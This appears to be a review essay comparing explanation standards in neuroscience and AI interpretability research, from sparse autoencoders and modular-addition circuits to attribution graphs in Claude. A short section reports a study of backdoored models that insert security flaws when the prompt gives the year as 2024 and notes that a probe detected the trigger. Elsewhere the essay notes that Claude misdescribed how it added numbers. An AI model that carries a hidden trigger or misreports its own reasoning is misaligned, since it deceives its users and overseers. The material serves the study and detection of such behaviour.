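Each d is a pattern, and its z is the amount of that pattern. In most of the experiments, the list had 64 times as many patterns as the layer had units, but only 32 of the z's could be nonzero at once. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a feature, such as whether a passage is about cooking. To check this, they often ask a language model to describe the text that activates a pattern, then test whether the description can be used to identify which words activate it.

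Heap and colleagues found that patterns from random networks often scored about as well on this test as patterns from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest, which had 6.9 billion weights. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. This suggests that many of the patterns simply detect particular words.

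Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each pattern, and this did separate trained networks from random ones. In random networks, most patterns responded to only one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, patterns in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something real in a trained network. They do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real. The problem may be worse for language than for other data. In earlier work on chess, sparse autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that words with a particular meaning are rare in ordinary text, so a tool that looks for rare patterns can find meaningful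 ones even if the network has learned nothing. This may not hold for chess, where useful ideas need not be rare.

The comparison with random networks depends on which ones researchers choose. A completely random network can show whether a result depends on training at all, while one that keeps the learned word codes can show whether the later layers add anything. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights were about the same size as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained network did. Someone who used only the untrained network for comparison might therefore overrate the tool.

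Neuroscientists can't make this comparison properly because nobody can give an animal a brain with normal anatomy and random synapses. The nearest equivalent in people may be the resting scans used to expose faulty statistics in brain imaging, but the people scanned had already learned a great deal, so their synapses weren't random.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even an explanation that fits a trained network far better than any random one may have many rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

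(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses. Méloux and colleagues therefore searched inside the network for circuits, meaning parts that still gave every correct answer without the rest of the network, and found 85. Next, they tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

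They also started from a formula and looked for units that carried out its steps. To test a match, they replaced a unit's activation with the one it had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas they tested matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The observations do not single out one explanation, a problem called lack of identifiability. As the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

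The problem may be less severe in networks that do more. "Exclusive or" has only four cases, so it rules out few explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, but a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in such models should show why.

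They also discuss whether having many explanations matters. If an explanation only has to predict and control what a network does, several may serve equally well. But someone who wants to know the mechanism has to choose between them, and preferring the smallest circuit does not always settle the choice. In the mouse with two pathways for freezing, for example, X alone and Y alone are equally small.

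*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a proof that an extra intervention can settle a case like this. If either X or Y were the whole mechanism, switching on the other in a quiet room would do nothing. Switching on either one makes the mouse freeze, so both must belong to the explanation. This works because the experimenter already knows which two pathways to test. In a large network, some backups may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose them is still an unsolved problem.

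## What interpretability research has explained in artificial networks

Mechanistic interpretability explains an artificial network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Its idea of explanation comes partly from the study of living things. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) adopt a definition of a mechanism close to Craver's and say that most research so far has addressed only fragments of the larger goal of reverse-engineering a whole network. The fullest explanations are of tiny networks that do one task.

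### The circuits programme

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that image-recognition networks contain features people can understand, connected by weights people can also understand. One example was a curve detector, a unit that responds to curves at a particular angle. Another unit, which detects cars, received positive weights from units that detect windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part, so the researchers could read from the weights roughly how the network recognises a car.

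Olah and colleagues also suggested that similar features and circuits would appear in different networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still treat this as a hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers could explain a circuit once and reuse the explanation, as with the fly's compass.

A more immediate problem was that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the same network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A circuit diagram made of such units is hard to read because nobody can say which meaning matters in a given case. The programme nevertheless laid the foundation for later work on language models and on small networks that do arithmetic, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

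### A network that adds on a circle

One of the small networks learned modular addition, the kind of addition we use with clocks. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because the numbers start again after 12. In arithmetic modulo 7 they start again after 6, so 5 + 4 is 9 − 7, or 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. It became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

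They found that it treats each number as a position on a circle. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of this angle, does the same for b, and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

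sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Its last layer then gives each possible answer, c, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is either zero or exactly k turns. For a wrong answer it is never a whole number of turns, because 113 is prime. The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with w = 2πk/7:

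| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score with k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency picks out the right answer, but the total score across frequencies does so by a much wider margin. This matters more with 113 numbers, where for any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so a wrong answer that scored high on one usually scored low on others.

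### How ablations tested the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the formula fitted. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 units in its main layer fairly closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. But a good fit is only a correlation, and some transistors in the video-game chip also seemed to follow the brightness of the screen. The researchers therefore changed the network and measured its loss with the same formula used to score Centaur's predictions. A lower loss is better, and guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

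| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the last layer is supposed to read | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten patterns | 5.27 |

The network performed better when the researchers removed what should be irrelevant according to the explanation, and worse than guessing when they removed what should be essential. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

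The explanation also showed what happens during grokking. The researchers tested how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The network mostly memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. It then built the circuit gradually over the next 8,000, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Nobody could have learned this from the network's outputs. However, the researchers could make these measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

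This explanation meets all four standards about as well as any explanation in the report's brain cases. It predicts the network's answers and the effects of changing its parts, describes what most of those parts do, and identifies what they compute. The reason for the computation is also known, since the researchers set the task. The explanation doesn't cover why training produces circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses that question for a similar two-layer network.

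### Another procedure for the same task

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same procedure when they varied the number of layers, the training data and the prime number. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that another small change could produce a different procedure. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. An almost identical network, with its attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between words or numbers) fixed in advance, used a procedure they call the Pizza.

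The Pizza also starts by putting the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, and in general all pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the point is on, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices. Its scores are:

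|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part measures how far the halfway point is from the centre, which causes a characteristic weakness. On the clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but both halfway points are at the centre, so the procedure can't distinguish the two sums.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by removing everything except one circle from the network's representation of each number. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed at certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, presumably because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

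With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have thought it mostly right, although it describes the wrong procedure. Finding circles inside the network would not have revealed the mistake, because both procedures use them. Choosing between the two explanations depended on a prediction about errors.

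Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and some used neither procedure. As the researchers gradually changed the network's attention or size, it switched abruptly from one procedure to another. This seriously weakens the hope that researchers can explain a circuit once and find it everywhere. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more general procedure that the different circuits share. If one exists, it would resemble Ermentrout and Kopell's equation, which applies to many neurons because it leaves out their differences.

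### Finding features in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and large models have billions of weights. Their units are usually polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Researchers think this is partly because a model represents more features than it has units, which they call superposition.

Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features, as these pairs of activations:

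d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Every feature changes the first unit's activation, so that unit has no single meaning. But if only one feature is present, the pair of activations shows which one. If the layer's activations are (0.5, 0.87), the simplest description is one part of d₁ and one part of d₂. Other descriptions also fit, because d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero, and adding the same amount of each leaves the activations unchanged. To choose the simplest description, a researcher has to assume that the layer is using as few features as possible.

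A sparse autoencoder makes this assumption during training. If x is a layer's activations and x̂ is the sum of patterns that approximates them, in amounts z₁, z₂ and so on, a common version of the training makes this total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many patterns, and λ sets its size. If λ is too small, the autoencoder uses so many patterns that they are hard to interpret, while too large a value makes it leave out much of what was in the layer. No value of λ guarantees that the patterns are the ones the model itself uses.

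Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features in this way from models with billions of weights. Feature labels can score well even on random networks, so researchers need to support a label with an experiment that changes the feature.

It is also difficult to trace how one of these features affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature typically combines a great many units, each of which applies its own rule to its inputs. They therefore used transcoders, which learn to produce a layer's output from its input instead of describing the layer's activations. A transcoder has more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time.

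### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to get from a specific prompt to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, make these graphs. They first train a transcoder whose features can each contribute to all the later layers of the model. They then replace the model's ordinary units with these features, leave the attention unchanged, and call the result a replacement model.

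The replacement is far from exact. In an 18-layer test model, it produced the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce and copy the original model's attention. The outputs now match perfectly, but only because the researchers have corrected them, so this does not show that the two models work in the same way. A feature's effect on a later feature is then a simple product:

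contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between them

If an earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the weight connecting it to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input. Researchers can break down each feature's input into such contributions and trace them back to the words of the prompt.

The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other items, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of items may remain, so the researchers have to group related features by hand before they can describe what the model is doing. Finally, they suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

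### What the graphs found in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features.

In one case, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it might have memorised. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both two-step reasoning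 and a shortcut.

The researchers also found evidence that, when writing rhyming couplets, the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and the model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

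When Claude added 36 and 59, some features represented a rough total near 92 and others represented the last digit, 5, which together gave 95. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, but Claude used something like a memorised table of sums rather than the circles in Nanda's network. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. It had probably learned this description from people's explanations, and the description had little to do with its own procedure.

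The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in contexts with no obvious connection to addition. In one citation, it helped predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared, apparently by adding 36 to a founding year of 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the same job in sums and citations, which a study of simple sums alone could not have shown.

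Researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended this work and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to measure precisely. They chose their case studies from the successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Insight into a quarter of the prompts is therefore much less than an explanation of a quarter of the model's behaviour.

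The graphs' largest known omission is attention. They show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when Claude gave the opposite of "small", the features for opposites contributed to the answer partly by changing where attention went, an important effect that the graph could not show.

The transcoder may also misdescribe the steps it does include. Its features can contribute directly to any later layer, and its training rewards it for using few of them. It might therefore represent several successive steps as one and still predict the right output.

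The interventions help with this problem, but they have weaknesses of their own. The experimental method guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also often had to make unusually large changes. In one experiment, they replaced features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave suitable synonyms in French and Chinese too, but they had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal. The experiment shows that the languages share some machinery, but a model pushed that far outside its normal range may not be working as it usually does.

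| What researchers explained | Prediction | Control | Mechanism | Computation | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Yes | Yes | Nearly complete | Yes | Many similar networks, but not all |
| Claude's answer about Dallas | Yes, for the changes tested | Yes | Main steps, but not the attention | Yes | One prompt and a few variations |
| Claude's rhymes | Partly | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Partly | Partly | About half the poems examined |
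| Claude's sums | Yes, for the changes tested | Yes | Main steps | Yes | Simple sums and some hidden ones |

These explanations are more precise and better tested than most explanations of mammalian behaviour. But nobody has combined them into a general account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

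### Useful methods or complete explanations

Many researchers hope that interpretability will make AI systems safer, for instance by revealing that a model is deceiving its users. In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They want researchers to check whether interpretability helps with practical tasks such as detecting deception, and whether simpler methods would work just as well.

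Lindsey and colleagues similarly caution that their method could easily miss the part of a model that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak reassurance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and the method would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%.

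Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should now aim for complete explanations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Nanda and others as an example of work that puts immediate uses first, such as monitoring a model or steering it by changing its activations, without requiring a complete explanation. They also cite Leo Gao, who argues for a complete causal understanding even if it takes far more effort. Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now appears to favour the practical approach.

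Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the appeal of the practical approach. In 2024, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple probe of the models' activations almost always detected when the behaviour had been triggered. The probe did not explain how the models produced the flaws or stop them from doing so, but a company could use such a warning to block the code.

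A defender of complete explanations would point out that these researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the trigger themselves. A probe that detects one known trigger may miss another that nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues' work on grokking is a better argument for full reverse engineering, since they found a circuit forming long before the network's performance on new examples changed. If researchers could do the same in a large model, they might detect a dangerous ability before it showed up in the model's behaviour.

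This kind of analysis is laborious. Nanda and colleagues say theirs took a great deal of manual work, and it covered only one network with one task. The Pizza shows that researchers might have to start again after a small change in a network's design. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) suggests also looking for general laws of how networks learn, and compares this to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such laws might explain why training favours one type of circuit over another, but they would describe broad averages, so researchers could not use them to tell whether a particular model is hiding something.

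For now, practical tests seem the better way to judge whether methods for large models are improving, because they measure whether a method beats a simple probe on new cases. An attribution graph can look convincing while leaving out much of the model's computation. But success on a practical test would be evidence of prediction or control, not necessarily of a correct explanation. In psychiatry, for example, lithium was an effective treatment even though Cade's explanation of why it worked was wrong.

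## Brains and artificial networks held to the same standards

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, and any comparison between explanations of the two has to allow for this. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, whose group proposed looking for circuits in image-recognition networks, described six advantages of studying artificial networks. Each removes an obstacle that has held neuroscientists back, but even with all six, most of the work of explaining the networks remains.

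### What full access to a network makes easier

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, without noise, while it responds to millions of inputs, and they can return to the same units later. The brain-wide mouse recordings cleanly separated only about 540 neurons per animal, out of roughly 70 million. A complete recording leaves out no important units, but it doesn't show which activity matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can represent properties of language that their task does not require.

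Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, whereas the worm's wiring map leaves out the strengths and signs of the connections. The weights and the input determine every activation exactly. The remaining problem is to work out which algorithm the network is carrying out. Olah wrote that people willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights, and Nanda and colleagues later came close to doing so for a network trained on modular addition. The task is harder in a language model, because attention changes which words affect which from one prompt to the next, somewhat as drifting molecules change what the worm's neurons do.

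Image-recognition networks often apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so thousands of units are copies of one detector. Olah estimated that the early layers of one such network, InceptionV1, have about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A small team can study 1,000 units one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but large ones still have billions of different weights.

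Suppose a unit responds to pictures of dogs. To find out what it detects, researchers can start with a picture of random noise and keep adjusting it to make the unit more active. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit probably detects heads, but if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes and responds to dogs because they have them. Neuroscientists have tried something similar with an artificial network standing in for real neurons, as in the V4 experiment, but Olah points out that the picture may then contain details that affect only the artificial network. The method can also mislead researchers who are studying artificial networks themselves. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which such pictures looked convincing but were only weakly connected to the network's computation.

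Interventions are also far more exact in artificial networks. Researchers can silence a unit, set it to any value or rewrite its weights without damaging its neighbours. Olah describes a game-playing program that researchers blinded to one kind of enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. Another team wrote a replacement for a large part of an image network by hand and spliced it into the original. This is a harder test than ablation because researchers have to know how a part works before they can build a replacement.

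Even a perfectly aimed intervention, however, can be difficult to interpret. When researchers remove some of a language model's attention, later parts of the model can make up for some of the loss. The weights have not changed, so the backup must have existed before the removal, like the second pathway in the mouse that freezes at a noise. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. Researchers had located the layers of a GPT model that seemed to carry certain facts, but a later study found that knowing a fact's location did not ensure that an edit there would change the fact as intended.

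Finally, researchers in different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a monkey soon loses access to it. But the circuits found in one shared network may not appear in others. Outsiders may also be unable to study a company's network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that an interface may let people use a model but prevent them from examining it.

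### What is easier to study in a brain

Brains have some advantages of their own, such as regions that are in roughly the same place in everyone. He and colleagues list an area that responds selectively to faces and a set of areas specialised for language. People with brain damage can lose language but still navigate, reason and do arithmetic, which is good evidence that these abilities depend on partly separate machinery. Researchers have barely begun to look for comparable regions in artificial networks.

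He and colleagues suggest that functions may be easier to locate in brains if neurons learn mainly from nearby signals, because such learning could produce more separate modules. But the modules may not be very neat, since signals about movement and reward turned up almost everywhere in the mouse recordings.

Researchers can also sort neurons into types by their shape, chemistry and connections. Doing so greatly simplified the model of the fly's visual system, much as reusing weights simplifies an image-recognition network. In most artificial networks, the units in a layer all follow the same rule and differ only in their weights, so researchers have no ready-made types to sort them into.

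Biologists can also compare species. Tufted titmice have place cells and quails apparently do not, which is a clue to what the cells are for, although the birds differ in many other ways. Artificial networks have no natural history of this kind, but their makers can repeat the training from a new random start, which biologists can't do. Hu and colleagues report that some circuits in language models carry out much the same procedure at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, even when different parts of the model perform it.

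### The best evidence from each field

| Standard | Brains | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Owls misjudge the direction of some sounds, as Jeffress's scheme predicts | A network reduced to one circle fails at the sums that the Pizza formula predicts |
| Control | Light creates a new bump in the fly's compass, and the old one vanishes | Replacing Texas features with California features changes Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento |
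| Mechanism | The owl's delay fibres and the cells that compare the two ears | The units that add modulo 113, most of which follow a known formula |
| Computation | The fly works out its heading from its turns and from landmarks | The network adds numbers by adding angles |
| Scope | Eye position from fish to primates, but few complex behaviours in any animal | Many small networks that add, and some insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried on one language model |

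The two columns are more alike than one might expect from the difference in access. Explanations of networks can be more exact. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their network's main layer with formulas, which nobody has done with any part of an owl's brain. But the owl, the fish and the fly were doing things that matter in their ordinary lives, whereas researchers built the addition network to study it. Explanations are much less complete for mammals and large language models.

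### Whether the two fields have traded places

*Trading places*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, describes neuroscience and machine learning as taking up each other's aims. Neuroscientists traditionally looked for causes, but they now also rank models by how well they predict neural activity, as Brain-Score does. Machine learning began as a way to build systems that predict, and some of its researchers now look for causal mechanisms inside those systems. The essay doubts that either change will be enough to explain how brains or networks work.

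The essay illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation with L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. L-DOPA can relieve slowness but also cause headaches, so a program might learn to predict from a patient's headaches that she will move more easily. If her doctor then treats the headaches with a painkiller, the program will wrongly predict that her slowness will return. A prediction based on her dopamine would still be right. On this view, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes. Researchers have to measure and change a system's parts to find out which predictions hold up this way, and a high score for predicting recordings can't replace that work.

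Interpretability researchers do intervene, but the essayist warns them about the tools they share with neuroscience. An intervention can make a function seem to depend on one part of a network when it doesn't. A simplified picture of a network's activity can fit the original data well but fail on new kinds of data. Researchers found these mistakes in artificial networks, where they could check, and neuroscientists may be making them without knowing it.

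The idea of a swap is slightly oversimplified. Neuroscientists still study causes, and optogenetics has made their interventions far more precise. The essay's example of a causal mechanism, the network that holds the eyes still, came from neuroscience. But the warnings apply to both fields, and the most serious is that finding a circuit may require more experiments than anyone could ever do.

### Why the smallest circuit can be hard to find

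Suppose an experimenter can silence any set of the roundworm's 302 neurons. She has two choices for each neuron, so the number of possible sets, including none and all of them, is:

2³⁰² ≈ 8 × 10⁹⁰

A machine that had tested a trillion sets every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹ by now, a negligible fraction of the total.

A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A computer can alphabetize 302 names almost instantly, without trying every order, even though there are far more possible orders than there are sets of neurons to silence. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether there is a similar shortcut for finding circuits. In the simplest version of their problem, a researcher has a network, one input and a number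 u, and wants to know whether some circuit of at most u units would by itself give the same output as the whole network for that input.

Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes n³ steps needs only about 28 million when n is 302. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is "NP-hard", which means a fast method for it would also solve a large family of well-known problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

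One of the proofs uses a problem that is easy to picture as a party. The host wants to know whether any k of the guests all know one another, and nobody has a method that stays fast whatever the value of k. Adolfi and colleagues designed a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and two more. They chose the weights so that k such guests exist exactly when the network contains a working circuit of this size:

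k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

For four guests, the circuit has 12 units: six for the pairs, four for the guests and the two extra ones. Anyone with a fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network could therefore use it to answer the host's question.

Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest does not help much. Adolfi and colleagues showed that, if the usual belief is right, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one. Their proofs already assume that the researcher can see and change everything, so full access does not help either. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, by Adolfi and van Rooij, reaches a similar conclusion about both natural and artificial systems. Neuroscientists with a complete wiring map and unlimited experiments would still face a hard search.

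### What worst-case results imply

These worst-case proofs imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on the networks people train or on brains that evolved. A network designed to represent a party may be much harder to analyse than one that has learned to add. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none is shorter. The essay in The Transmitter therefore goes too far in calling the barriers to finding circuits "insurmountable".

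If the usual belief is right, the results rule out a general method that is always fast and always correct. Researchers need to know something about a system's structure before they search it. Chalfie and colleagues, for example, used the worm's wiring to narrow 302 neurons down to a few candidates before they killed any. Adolfi and colleagues also conclude that success will depend on such knowledge. They add that being able to see and change everything may be overrated, or even a distraction. That seems too strong, since Nanda and colleagues could hardly have confirmed their explanation without that access.

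In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), the same three researchers show that some easier questions have fast answers. Suppose the experimenter wants any working circuit that includes at least one unit it can't do without. She puts the 302 units in some order and silences the first half. If the behaviour survives, she also silences half of the rest, and if it fails, she restores half of those she has just silenced. She continues in this way until she finds a point at which silencing one more unit stops the behaviour. This takes at most nine experiments, provided the behaviour is present when she silences nothing and absent when she silences everything. She then has a working circuit and one unit that it needs, although the circuit may contain hundreds of irrelevant units.

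The difficulty also depends on what counts as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that people have reverse-engineered a circuit when they can work out the fewest changes that would make it behave in a desired way. Under certain assumptions, no program could do this for every circuit, however long it ran. But a program can do it for some standard kinds of system, so someone studying one particular circuit may still succeed even when the problem has no general solution.

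### From an experiment to a mechanism

If no method works for every network, a lot depends on which explanations researchers choose to test and what they conclude from the results. Several groups have proposed rules for both, mostly based on neuroscientists' experience.

Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies find a part of a model that affects a behaviour and stop there. They want researchers to define the ability they are explaining, describe a procedure for it, break the procedure into basic operations and only then say which parts carry these out. Their example is how a language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The task is to supply the missing item given a subject, "France", and a relation, "capital". In one possible procedure, each word raises the scores of the answers it goes with. If "France" adds 2 to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" adds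 2 to "Paris" and "London", then "Paris" has the highest score, 4.

A procedure this definite can still be wrong. Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which would probably expose a false explanation. They suggest checking whether an untrained network, or some other procedure, would give the same result. The film-review probe that succeeded on a random network would have failed such a test.

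He and his colleagues organise the methods of both fields by Marr's three levels. For example, to learn how a language model deceives people, researchers should first decide what counts as deception and when the model does it. They can then ask how the model represents the truth and its own departure from it, and which circuits are responsible. He and his colleagues think most interpretability research has concentrated on the circuits and neglected what the system is doing.

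Researchers can apply Marr's levels to the same network in different ways. Engineers train image-recognition networks to name objects, but many of these networks rely on texture. He and colleagues point out that one researcher could describe this as doing the right task by an unusual procedure, and another as doing a different task, recognising textures. The two would agree on every fact about the network and disagree only about which level its reliance on texture belongs to.

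Researchers also need a way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on several schools in the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different facts. One approach they favour is to use an explanation to prove how well a network performs. Running all 12,769 sums would prove that a network adds correctly modulo 113, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. This test would reward both accuracy and simplicity, though such proofs are very hard to produce for large models.

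Hu and colleagues concentrate on the gaps between different kinds of evidence. They begin with a warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then offer five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons or whole populations, as a guess that may be wrong.
- Show that the system uses a piece of information, not just that the information is present.
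- Find out what a part does, not just that it matters.
- Work out how the parts depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same in other conditions and other systems, and reconsider the original choice if necessary.

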